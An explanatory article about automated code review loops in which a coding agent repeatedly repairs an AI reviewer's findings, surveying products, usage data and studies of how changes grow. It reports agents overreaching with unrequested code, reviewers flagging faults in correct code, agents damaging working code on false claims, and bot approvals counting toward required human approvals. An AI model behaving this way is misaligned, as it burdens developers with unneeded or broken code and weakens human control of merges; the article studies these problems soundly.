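# Automated code review loops that make small changes grow

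## How a coding agent and an automated reviewer work in a loop

In an automated code review loop, one language model writes a change to a computer program and another reads the change and lists its problems. The first model then edits the change to fix them, and the review runs again. These loops spread in 2025 and 2026, as language models took over much of the writing of software and people could no longer read everything the models produced. The loops catch real mistakes, but they can also make a small change grow. Each review finds something more to fix and each fix adds lines, so a change that began with a dozen lines can end with hundreds, sometimes with new bugs among them.

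### Changes, tests and review

Programmers keep a project's code in a shared store called a repository and change it in small steps. The *diff* of a change is the set of lines it removes and adds. To propose a change, a programmer opens a *pull request*, which shows colleagues the diff and lets them comment beside each line. If they accept the change, someone merges it into the shared code, and everyone else builds on it from then on.

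Most projects also have a *test suite*, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the right answers. Many projects run the suite automatically whenever a pull request changes. Its main use is to catch a *regression*, something that worked before an edit and fails after it. But a suite covers only the cases somebody thought of, so it can pass while the code is wrong.

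In *code review*, somebody other than the author reads the diff before the merge and looks for bugs, missing tests and hard-to-follow code. Review used to keep pace with writing because, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. But a *coding agent*, a language model that edits files and runs commands to make a change, can produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a page. The obvious response was to automate the reading as well, with an *automated reviewer*, a language model that reads a change and reports problems in it. The same model can do both jobs under different instructions.

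### One round, step by step

Take an invented example. A shopping site shows prices in the visitor's own currency and asks a remote server for the exchange rate. When that server stops answering, the page hangs. A developer tells the coding agent to make the site give up after five seconds and use the last known rate instead. The agent finds the right function, rewrites it, runs the test suite, which passes, and opens a pull request with this diff:

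```diff
-async function fetchRate(currency) {
-  const reply = await fetch(RATES_URL + currency);
-  return (await reply.json()).rate;
+async function fetchRate(currency, limit = 5) {
+  const signal = AbortSignal.timeout(limit);
+  try {
+    const reply = await fetch(RATES_URL + currency, { signal });
+    return (await reply.json()).rate;
+  } catch (error) {
+    if (error.name === "TimeoutError") return lastRate(currency);
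+    throw error;
+  }
 }
```

This change removes three lines, marked with a minus, and adds nine, marked with a plus, for a total of 12 changed lines. The new version starts a timer, requests the rate, and uses the stored rate if the timer runs out first.

The new pull request triggers the automated reviewer. Software around the model assembles a prompt (the text a model receives as input) from the diff, the review instructions and usually some of the surrounding code. The model returns *findings*, each a reported problem tied to a place in the code. Commercial reviewers add more steps. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a reviewer that examines a pull request from several angles, tries to refute its own findings, sorts those that remain and posts them as comments. A worked example in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* labels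 each finding "Important" or "Nit". A *nit* is a true but minor finding that need not hold up the change.

A first review of the timeout change might plausibly produce these findings:

- The limit is in the wrong unit. `AbortSignal.timeout` counts in milliseconds, so the site will give up after five thousandths of a second and nearly always show an old rate.
- No test covers a server that fails to answer. Add tests for a slow reply, for no reply, and for an error other than a timeout.
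- `limit` could be negative or not a number. Check it before starting the clock.

The wrong unit is a serious bug. The test suite missed it because the tests replace the remote server with a stand-in that replies immediately. The request for tests is also reasonable, since a test with a deliberately slow server would have exposed the bug, though people will disagree about how many tests a function of this size needs. The check on `limit` would guard against an improbable input. Every caller on the site leaves `limit` at its default, so a negative number could get in only if somebody later wrote a call that passed one. The reviewer is still right that the function lacks the check. A *false finding*, by contrast, would report a problem that does not exist in the code, for instance that the function never returns the stored rate.

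The findings then go into the coding agent's prompt, alongside the original task and any code the agent has read. The agent works through them. Changing 5 to 5000 fixes the bug without lengthening the diff, because that line is already in it. The tests might add 25 lines and the guard three. The agent runs the suite again and pushes (uploads) the new version to the pull request.

That completes one *round*, a review followed by a set of repairs. The diff has grown from 12 lines to 40, and the push triggers another review. 28 of the 40 lines exist only because of the previous review, and the reviewer may find problems in them too, such as a test that depends on the speed of the machine or an unclear error message in the guard. A *review loop* is this cycle of review and repair, repeated until a stopping rule ends it.

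### What can end the loop

The loop ends most simply when a review has no findings. The code-hosting site GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that the reviewer in its AI assistant, Copilot, makes no comment in 29% of its reviews and averages about 5.1 comments per review. Those figures cover pull requests of every kind, so they do not show how often a third or fourth review of the same change has no findings.

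The coding agent can also end the loop by dismissing the remaining findings as wrong or not worth an edit. It then pushes no new code to trigger another review. Some designs use a separate model, called a judge, only to determine whether the work is done. A person can merge the pull request, close it or tell the agent to stop. The surrounding software can limit the time, money or number of rounds.

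Ending the loop and merging the change are separate decisions, and teams often reserve the merge for a person. Anthropic warns in its course material that requiring one or two approvals is not enough to ensure this, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the total. It therefore advises teams to require approval from the people who own the code.

### Products that repair review comments

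Until recently, a person passed the reviewer's findings to the coding agent, and so saw them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed its users copying comments from one tool and pasting them into another, and removed that step in February 2026. *Closing the Agent Loop* (Cognition, 2026) explains that Devin can pick up comments from Cognition's own reviewer, or from any other bot that comments on pull requests, and fix the problems they report. A team can also set the reviewer to run on every push of new code. With both settings on, each fix triggers a review, which triggers another fix if it finds a problem. Cognition describes this as an agent fixing its code until it is "fully correct", while people make the decisions about architecture and product direction. It also says the feature "massively increased" its own spending on Devin.

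Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gained a similar command, `/ship`, in November 2026. Osmani (2026) describes it in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. The command commits the developer's pending changes, opens a pull request if none exists, and runs a review unless the reviewer has already covered that version. It then fixes the findings it judges valid and may leave the rest alone. For up to seven days, it watches the pull request and deals with failed tests, conflicts with other people's changes and new comments. The watch ends earlier if somebody merges or closes the pull request, or types `/ship stop`. If the developer has told the command to read another bot's comments, it treats each one as a claim to check against the code.

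Administrators can turn on the same kind of repair for a whole repository through an agent called PR Steward. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agent posts a comment after every push explaining what it changed and how to undo it, and that it does not approve or merge anything. Administrators can also set how often reviews run and cap monthly spending on reviews and repairs.

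A developer using GitHub's command-line version of Copilot can start each round of repairs by typing `/pr fix feedback`. The agent then reads all the comment threads, makes the requested changes, pushes them and replies in each thread it has addressed, as GitHub's *Manage pull requests* describes.

### How common the arrangement is in 2026

Both halves of the loop are now ordinary. On the writing side, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. GitHub treats the figure as a floor, since it can count only the agents it detects. Developers' own estimates are of the same order. When JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers about their previous month's work, they reported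 on average that agents had written about 47% of their code outright. (The averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%, so the number is a rough one.)

Copilot had completed more than 60 million code reviews by March 2026, less than a year after its reviewer became generally available. By GitHub's count, it accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. These figures exclude other companies' automated reviewers.

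None of these figures measures how often coding agents and automated reviewers are used together. The closest evidence is a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (This matches the JetBrains figure only by coincidence, since the JetBrains figure is a share of code rather than of respondents.) CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey, and the sample is small, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

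The survey also suggests that few teams leave the whole process to models. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These answers are compatible with the 47%, since a loop can run several rounds unattended before a person checks the result. The newest products make it easiest to switch on the fully automatic version, in which findings go straight from reviewer to agent, but if three quarters of teams usually check the findings themselves, that version is probably much rarer than 47%.

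The person at the end of the loop may receive a large change. In the same survey, 67% said that pull requests had grown. Kerner reports this figure along with a remark from CodeRabbit's chief executive that people respond by skimming. Respondents were not asked why pull requests had grown, and agents may write longer changes even before any review.

### Where growth can start

Suppose the timeout change is 300 lines long when it leaves the loop. Developers have reported similar growth in real projects. The growth could have started in any of four places, and the guard on `limit` illustrates all four.

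The reviewing model may be inclined to report something whenever it reviews code, and a missing guard is easy to report for almost any function. Or the model may only be following its instructions. It will bring up negative time limits if told to report every conceivable problem, but may not if told to look for bugs likely to affect users.

The outcome also depends on how the coding agent responds. Faced with the same comment, an agent could decline to act, add three lines, or write a general module for validating settings, with its own error types and tests. Writing the module would be *overreach*, which means making edits beyond what the finding asked for. Finally, the stopping rule determines how many more chances there are for the change to grow. A loop that runs until the reviewer has nothing left to report will go on to review the guard and its tests, while a loop that stops once the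 serious bugs are gone would have ended with the correction from 5 to 5000.

These causes can also reinforce one another, and a 300-line diff looks much the same whichever of them produced it. Telling them apart requires a record of what the reviewer reported in each round, what the agent changed in response, and how long the diff was afterwards.

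## Recognising and measuring growth caused by review

Teams rarely keep a record of growth caused by review. Most accounts of runaway loops come from people who happened to notice one, and they usually include no measurements.

### Reports from users

A user of Replit, a service that builds apps from written instructions, complained about such a loop in a post on the company's forum, *Agent is battling until eternity with the 'code reviewer'*. Until the user stopped it, the agent kept answering the reviewer and adding functions that a simple app did not need. Another user had seen an earlier version of the product go too far in the same way, and usually ended those discussions by asking for only the critical recommendations and rejecting the unnecessary ones outright.

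A commenter on Hacker News had the same trouble while personally deciding what to do about each issue the model listed. Whenever the model had made the changes and the commenter asked for issues again, new ones appeared, partly because of the previous fixes. Many were valid, which made the loop hard to leave. Each time, the commenter had to consider whether a very rare case justified more complicated code.

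Lawson (2026), in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, describes telling an agent to review the code, fix everything of medium severity or above, and repeat. Lawson finds that this can work, but the agent tends to add one complication per bug. Lawson compares these complications to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to correct their predictions. Lawson also observes that in a complex system the agents will find roughly as many bugs as the user asks for, including old bugs unrelated to the change.

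These are anecdotes, and none gives the size of a diff before and after review. People whose loops stopped after two rounds also have little reason to post about it.

*PR Churn Pitfalls When Using LLM Tools* (2026) audits a program written entirely by Claude, over 115 pull requests. Two automated reviewers, CodeRabbit and Copilot, reported 1,830 findings, or about 16 per pull request. By type of work, 634 findings concerned tests, 590 new features, 343 documentation and 142 bug fixes. Most of the remainder concerned build settings.

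The audit also names 26 recurring mistakes. Bad formatting in documentation was the most common, with 139 findings, and an ordinary format checker would have caught it before any review. Next came 94 inaccurate claims in documentation and 93 tests that confirmed a call to another function without checking the values it received. There were 74 security weaknesses, such as login tokens in web addresses. (The counts for all 26 mistakes add up to only about 1,125, so some 700 findings have no listed category.)

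The sixteen findings per pull request may reflect a runaway loop, but the audit data can't confirm this because they don't separate findings on the original code from findings on repairs, or show how much longer the changes became. Much of the extra code was probably worth having, as it would be if it stopped a change from leaking login tokens.

Larger samples suggest that automated review typically has a modest effect on the size of changes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares projects that adopted Copilot's reviewer with a control group. After adoption, bots opened more pull requests and added 3.8% more code in each one on average, while pull requests written by people got smaller. On a 12-line change, 3.8% is less than half a line. But this average could easily hide a few changes that grew enormously, and it does not isolate the pull requests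 in which an agent changed code in response to its own review comments.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, among suggestions developers adopted, the average increase in code lines was 0.241 for those from AI agents and 0.087 for those from people. The agents' suggestions also made the code more complex. Part of the gap in added lines may come from what agents and people comment on, since requests for missing checks add more code than requests for clearer names.

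### Growth that begins before any review

A long diff at the end of a loop is weak evidence that the reviewer caused the growth, because coding agents often write too much before any review. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) tested this by planting one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew a minimal repair for each function, which never touched more than two lines. One function needed only a one-line change, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly input checks and data conversions that no test required. Some other models typically inserted only two lines for the same function.

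Nobody had asked for those 60 lines, and a team that used the same model in a review loop and looked only at the final diff might well have blamed the reviewer for them.

On larger tasks, much of the extra length consists of tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful changes by 18 models. Most of them solved issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. On these issues, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the issue, but the ratio was only 1.09 outside test files.

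Goel and colleagues also measured how much of the code was unnecessary. They undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, against about 14% for developers. However, the tests miss a good deal of useful behaviour. When the researchers also compared how the programs behaved on further inputs, the figures fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers.

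The timing of the edits is more useful than these totals for judging a review loop. In 4,860 of the SWE-bench runs, the agent reached a point where all its own tests passed, and in 3,035 of those it kept editing. The number of code blocks in those changes then rose by only about 2%, from 7,269 to 7,419. Of the 2,939 changes that already solved the problem at that point, later edits altered the program's own code in only 208. Most of the others gained only tests, documentation or settings, or ended up unchanged.

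The agents in these runs worked alone, so on tasks like these, an agent without a reviewer adds little program code once its tests pass. If the program code in a review loop doubles after that point, the review is the most likely explanation.

### Longer patches from systems that revise repeatedly

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing repeated revision with a single attempt. It took 28 systems from the public SWE-bench Verified ranking of November 2025 and, for every problem a system had solved, compared the system's patch (the finished change) with the developer's. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines, and its patches raised cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, by 44% more.

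Luo and colleagues then sorted the systems by design, using published papers, technical reports and code. Systems that repeatedly revised a candidate patch changed about five times as many lines as developers (406% more), while the others changed about twice as many (96% more). These averages overstate the difference between the two groups. The effect size was 0.21, which means that a random patch from the systems that revised repeatedly would be longer than a random patch from the others only about 60% of the time.

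This is an association, as the paper itself states, and it could arise in several ways without revision causing the growth. The systems used different models and saw different amounts of surrounding code. Those near the top of the ranking wrote longer patches than those near the bottom, so more capable systems may both revise more and write more. Some of the length also came from extra tests and bug-reproduction scripts, which the four systems with the longest patches were the most likely to leave behind. And "revision" here may only mean that an agent tried again after a failed test, with no reviewer involved. The result is consistent with review loops lengthening changes, but it can't show how much of the length a reviewer causes.

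*Refine After Generation* reports that systems explicitly instructed to keep the patch small changed 209% more lines than developers, while systems with no such instruction changed 191% more. In a summary with the same title, Vaughan concludes that these instructions do not work and advises readers to stop relying on them. Vaughan leaves out the systems whose instructions encouraged small changes indirectly, which changed only 50% more lines than developers. Vaughan also treats a comparison between different products as if it were an experiment. The makers of some systems may have added the instruction because their system wrote long patches, in which case even a useful instruction would appear not to work.

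Zhu and colleagues ran this experiment on their short functions, giving the same models the same bugs with and without a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". They measured excess change as the share of the function's tokens (words and symbols) that a model changed, minus the share that the minimal repair would change. The request lowered the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

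The instruction helps, at least when the repair is small and the code fits on a page. This result is better evidence about the instruction than the ranking is. Neither study tested an agent that had this instruction and received a list of review findings, each calling for more code.

Luo and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite finished patches more concisely and tried it on the output of four systems. The average excess in length over developers' patches fell from 242% to 4%, while each system solved between 4 fewer and 24 more of the 500 problems. When they simply asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger general-purpose model, to do the same job, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer problems. A team that ends its loop by telling a model to trim the diff should therefore run the tests again, but should not assume that they will catch everything the model removes.

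### Checks to run on a pull request

Anyone with a pull request's history can make rough measurements of this kind. It helps if the agent saves each round's repairs as a separate commit (a recorded set of edits) and names the findings those repairs address.

The easiest check compares the size of the diff now with its size when the tests first passed. Suppose `main` is the shared code and somebody has attached the label `first-pass` to that earlier version. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, then gives both sizes:

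```
git diff --shortstat main...first-pass
git diff --shortstat main...HEAD
```

In the timeout example, one round of review took the change from 9 added lines and 3 removed to 37 added and 3 removed. Of the 28 new lines, 25 are tests. Running the commands on only the program's own folder, which leaves out the tests, shows that the program code went from 12 changed lines to 15.

This comparison excludes what the agent wrote before the review, such as GPT-5.4's 60 lines. But the size comparison uses the first passing version of the timeout change as the ideal, and that version had the wrong unit.

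New findings can concern the original change, earlier repairs or older code. `git blame` is enough to tell these apart, because it lists the commit that last changed each line. Suppose the second review of the timeout change has four findings, and three of them concern the new tests and the guard on `limit`. Most of the findings are then about code added in response to the reviewer's previous comments. If that share stays high from round to round, the loop's own repairs are leading to most of the new findings.

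A finding on a repair can still be correct. For example, a new test that fails whenever the machine is busy needs fixing. The sorting is also only approximate, because `git blame` attributes a whole line to its latest edit, even if that edit changed a single character.

Sometimes a reviewer keeps producing findings that the repairs did not cause. Atomic Object's *Our AI Code Review Workflow, 7 Months Later* describes a reviewer that produced new "must-fix" findings on every run, some of them on code that the latest change had not touched. At the time of writing, the team was overriding the review on most of its pull requests. The reviewer was reporting different problems each time it read the code, so shorter repairs would not have helped much.

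Another useful check is whether a finding has already been dealt with. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests models on multi-round reviews, found that the models sometimes report a defect as new after a fix has removed it. An agent that acts on such a comment adds code for a problem that no longer exists.

Edits that a later round undoes are a sign of a loop going in circles. The reviewer might ask for the guard on `limit`, then object that it is unnecessary, then ask for it again. Comparing the total number of lines added across all commits with the number added in the final diff gives a measure of this. If the commits added 90 lines and the final diff adds 60, later edits removed or rewrote the other 30. Agents also undo edits without any reviewer. In 1,259 of the 2,939 runs that Goel and colleagues examined, everything the agent changed after its tests first passed had cancelled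 out by the end. An undone edit therefore counts against the review only if a finding prompted it.

A cruder signal is the number of commits. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed thousands of merged pull requests by coding agents from late 2024 to mid-2025. Within a given repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days of the merge. A long commit history is a reason to read the final change carefully, but it doesn't show that the extra commits caused the problems, since difficult changes take more commits and also break more often.

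Line counts also miss some of what Lawson complains about, because a loop can add many special cases to a function without making the diff very long. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) therefore uses two measures, verbosity and structural erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Structural erosion measures how much complexity has accumulated in functions that were already complicated. It weights each function by its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length. A function with 4 paths and 16 lines has a weight of 16. If repairs bring it to 12 paths and 36 lines, its weight rises to 72, although it is only 20 lines longer.

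### Telling needed repairs from padding

None of these measurements shows whether the first draft needed the extra work. The method that Goel and colleagues used gives a partial answer by undoing one repair and rerunning the tests. If no test fails, the repair is a candidate for removal.

A change that the check marks as unneeded should be only a candidate for removal. In the timeout example, the original tests would still pass if somebody changed 5000 back to 5, as they did the first time, so the check would mark the most important repair in the loop as unneeded. Only the new test with a slow server would fail. The order in which one undoes changes therefore matters too, because undoing that test first would make the repair look unneeded.

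Goel and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong when the checker has only the tests an agent can see (its own and the project's existing ones). Removing every block that those tests could pass without took out 67% of the unneeded code, but fewer than half of the removed blocks were unneeded, and 11% of the trimmed changes no longer solved the problem. Asking each model to justify every part of its own change, and to drop what it could not justify, was safer but less thorough. The models removed 36% of the unneeded code and broke 2% of the changes, and about 66% of what they removed was unneeded.

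For a single pull request, someone who knows the project can probably do better by reading each repair and asking whether they would have requested it from a colleague. By that standard, the unit correction and at least one slow-server test would stay. People would disagree about the guard on `limit`.

A team can also estimate the reviewer's share of the growth directly by taking the first version that passed its tests and continuing from it twice, once with the review loop and once with only a request to check the work and finish it. If both copies end up about the same length, the reviewer isn't causing the growth. One pair of runs proves little, because models vary from run to run, but ten or twenty pairs from the team's own projects would be more informative than any of the published averages.

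### How the growth adds up

Whether a loop dies out depends mainly on how many new findings each fix creates. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first review of the timeout change has five findings instead of three, and the agent fixes every finding in each review. Each fix adds 15 lines and leads to an average of 0.8 new findings in the next review.

The first round then has 5 fixes, the second 5 × 0.8 = 4, the third 3.2, and so on. (Fractions make sense here as averages over many such loops.) Adding up all the rounds gives

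5 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.8² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25 fixes.

At 15 lines each, the 25 fixes add 375 lines to a change that began with 12. The reviewer asked for five of the fixes at the start, and the other 20 respond to findings that earlier fixes created.

If the agent instead accepts half of the findings in every round, it makes 2.5 fixes in the first round. Each fix still leads to 0.8 new findings, but the agent acts on only half of them, so each fix leads to 0.4 further fixes. The total is 2.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 4.2 fixes and 63 lines. Accepting half of the findings cuts the growth to a sixth, because rejecting a finding also prevents the findings that its fix would have created.

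If the first round has five fixes, each fix creates one new finding, and the agent accepts every finding, then each later round also has five fixes and the total grows without limit. If each fix creates more than one new finding, the rounds get bigger.

If a reviewer instead always reports three findings, whatever the state of the code, and each fix adds 15 lines, the code grows by 45 lines a round for as long as the loop runs. Accepting only half of the findings would halve that rate, but the loop would still not end on its own. The table compares the extra lines after different numbers of rounds, using the same invented values.

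| Rounds completed | 0.8 new findings per fix, all accepted | 0.8 new findings per fix, half accepted | One new finding per fix, all accepted | Always three findings, all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 38 | 75 | 45 |
| 3 | 183 | 59 | 225 | 135 |
| 5 | 252 | 62 | 375 | 225 |
| 10 | 335 | 62 | 750 | 450 |
| No limit on rounds | 375 | 63 | no end | no end |

After five rounds, the loop whose reviewer always reports three findings has added fewer lines than the loop with 0.8 new findings per fix, although the second loop will eventually stop by itself. The size of the diff early on is therefore a poor guide to whether a loop will end. The number of findings per round is a better guide, since it stays at three in the first loop but falls from 5 to 4 to 3.2 in the second. At 45 lines a round, the first loop would add 2,250 lines over 50 rounds, a number of rounds that at least one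 real pull request has reached.

Real counts are harder to interpret. In *The Never‑Ending AI Code Review*, Victoria reports 12 findings in the first review of a project, 8 in the second and 5 in the third, after fixing each batch before the next review. Each count is about two thirds of the one before, and at that rate the total would level off at around 35. But each review covered the whole project, and later ones also found old problems that earlier ones had missed, such as login tokens in the logs. The fixes did not create all of the later findings, so two thirds is too high an estimate of new findings per fix. That number is the count of findings in earlier fixes divided by the number of fixes in the previous round.

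## Why reviewing models report faults in sound code

Some automated reviewers keep reporting problems after the real ones are gone, so a change can keep growing even if the coding agent makes every repair perfectly. Some of the extra findings are trivial, and others are false. An agent that acts on a false finding edits code that already worked.

### Repeated bug-fixing by two small models

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured how often such edits break correct programs. They chose 20 problems at random from a collection of programming contests and, for each, 40 C++ programs that contestants had submitted, typically about 40 lines long. The 800 programs included both correct and incorrect ones. The study counts a program as correct if it passes all the hidden tests within the time limit.

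Two small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then searched the programs for bugs over up to 100 turns. On each turn, the model received a program and returned an edited version, which became its next input. It had no memory of earlier turns, including which lines it had already changed. In some runs it rewrote the whole file every turn. In others it named the most important bug and replaced only the affected lines, or answered "None" if it found no bug.

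The *repair rate* is the chance that one turn makes an incorrect program correct, and the *damage rate* is the chance that it makes a correct program incorrect. The table gives both for runs that started from a correct program. In the runs without randomness, the model always picked the most probable next token, so the same program always led to the same edit.

| Model and type of edit | Repair rate, no randomness | Damage rate, no randomness | Repair rate, some randomness | Damage rate, some randomness |
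|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edits | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.0% | 21.6% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, single edits | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

In these runs, the model itself had broken every incorrect program. With single edits and some randomness, Gemini broke a working program about one time in five and fixed a program it had broken about one time in fifty. Under the same settings, its repair rate was even lower, at 0.7%, for programs that were buggy from the start.

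The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, edit type, randomness and starting point, including those that started from buggy programs. The exception was Gemini rewriting whole files without randomness, which repaired 10.1% of incorrect programs per turn and damaged 7.3% of correct ones.

Rewriting the whole file did much less damage per turn than making single edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep the logic consistent when it rewrites everything at once, while a single edit often needs a matching change elsewhere that has to wait for a later turn. Once a model has rewritten a file in the form it tends to produce, it also mostly copies that file on later turns, which is probably another reason.

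These rates give a rough idea of where such a loop ends up. Let r be the repair rate, d the damage rate and p the share of programs that are correct. On each turn, a share p × d of the programs breaks and a share (1 − p) × r recovers. The total stops changing when these are equal:

p × d = (1 − p) × r, so p = r / (r + d)

With Gemini's single edits and some randomness, the share of correct programs would eventually settle at 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.216), or about 8%. If all the programs were correct at the start, 78% would be correct after one turn, 49% after three and 15% after ten. With whole-file edits, about 86% would still be correct after ten turns.

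The 8% figure is a rough estimate because the formula treats all programs alike. A model may leave one program alone on every turn and break another immediately, and a program that has been through several bad edits is harder to fix than one with a single wrong line. If the formula held exactly, the starting point would make no difference, but the rates from runs that started with buggy programs give 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.187), or about 4%.

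The damage rate also understates how often the models reported bugs that did not exist, since a false report does no damage if the resulting edit is harmless. In this experiment, the same model found and fixed the bugs. Separating the two jobs doesn't remove the danger, because coding agents often act on false claims that their work is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that they damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs.

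### Edits made and undone

Many of the runs without randomness never settled on a final program. They entered a cycle, in which the model kept returning to versions it had already produced. In one program, which calculated with the length of a domain name, Gemini made this edit:

```diff
-q *= l - k + 1;
+q *= l - k;
```

On the next turn, it made the opposite edit:

```diff
-q *= l - k;
+q *= l - k + 1;
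```

The model gave a confident explanation of where the variable `l` stops with each edit. In the first explanation, it also misread the code. It objected to `l - k` and recommended `l - k + 1`, but the program already contained `l - k + 1`, and the edit removed it.

Some cycles alternate between a working program and a broken one, so whether the result works depends on the turn on which the loop stops. Single edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites did. To check whether the reasoning before each single edit caused this difference, Wang-Lin and colleagues also had the model write the same kind of reasoning before rewriting the whole file.

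The lack of memory probably made cycles more common, since a model with access to its previous edit might have avoided reversing it. But an automated reviewer that starts afresh after every push, with only the current diff, has much the same limitation.

Even the runs that settled often ended for reasons unrelated to code quality. The model sometimes answered "None", tried to replace text that was not in the program, or filled its answer with repeated comments. In one case, Gemini reported a misplaced `break` statement and then replaced the lines with identical ones. A tool that only checked whether the file had changed would have treated this as a clean review.

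### An internal signal for "buggy"

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen for something that controls how readily it edits. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, then shift the activations in that direction while the model writes.

To find such a direction, they asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug, with "Y" and "N" as the only possible answers. They kept the programs for which the model gave one of the answers a probability above 90%. For each layer, they then averaged the activations h over the "Y" programs and subtracted the average over the "N" programs:

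v = average h for "Y" − average h for "N"

During the bug-fixing runs, they added a multiple of this direction, v, to the activations, h, giving h + γv. A positive γ pushes the model towards "buggy" and a negative γ pushes it away.

With γ at −0.5, Qwen stopped editing altogether, so all the correct programs stayed correct and none of the incorrect ones were fixed. With γ at +0.5, it went on editing for slightly longer, but it also began trying to replace lines that were not in the program, which ended runs early. The effect was clear on a program that only prints "Hello, World!". Under a strong positive push, the model reported that this correct program used a "deprecated namespace". Under a strong negative push, it reported that the text was correct in a version that printed "Hello, Word!".

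Two checks suggest that the direction is more than the model's preparation to write the letter "Y". It did not line up with the numbers that select "Y" over "N", and it also raised and lowered the number of issues Qwen reported when asked to count them, a task the researchers had not used to find the direction.

Wang-Lin and colleagues interpret the direction as the model's internal representation of buggy code, which sometimes activates by mistake. They sorted the programs by Qwen's own answers, not by test results, so a more cautious reading is that the direction represents a readiness to report bugs. Either way, turning it down removed the real repairs along with the false ones, so it can't be used to suppress only the false findings.

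### How much reviewers differ

These damage rates are not a reliable estimate for a current commercial reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024) are small models, and the programs were short. The models also had no tests and no description of what each program was meant to do. Without a description, a model has to infer the code's purpose, and a wrong inference makes correct code look faulty.

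Revision can also fix more solutions than it breaks. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model revised its own solutions using predictions of what the code would do when run. It broke 5.0% of the solutions that had passed the hidden tests and fixed 10.4% of those that had failed.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares reviewers more fairly. It tested twelve models on 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Both modules in a pair had the same specification, but one was correct and the other had a bug, usually a real mistake by a code-writing model. Each reviewer received the specification and one module at a time, and had to decide whether the module was correct. A *false rejection* is a verdict that a correct program is wrong. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

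| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

The twelve models together rejected correct code 325 times and missed only 59 bugs. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so they differed almost entirely in how much correct code they rejected. A team that chose its reviewer by the share of bugs caught would have ranked GPT-4.1 near the top, although it rejected more than half of the correct modules.

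False rejections were rarely random. Mahmud had three models each review every module five times with some randomness, and for 93% to 94% of the modules all five verdicts agreed. A majority vote did not improve accuracy. In a review loop, a reviewer that wrongly objects to a piece of code will therefore probably keep objecting until the agent changes it.

Results for ordinary software are milder. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models judge short Python and Java programs against written requirements. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs on average, ranging from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 10.8%, six times its rate on the hardware modules, so a reviewer's score on one kind of code does not reliably predict its score on another.

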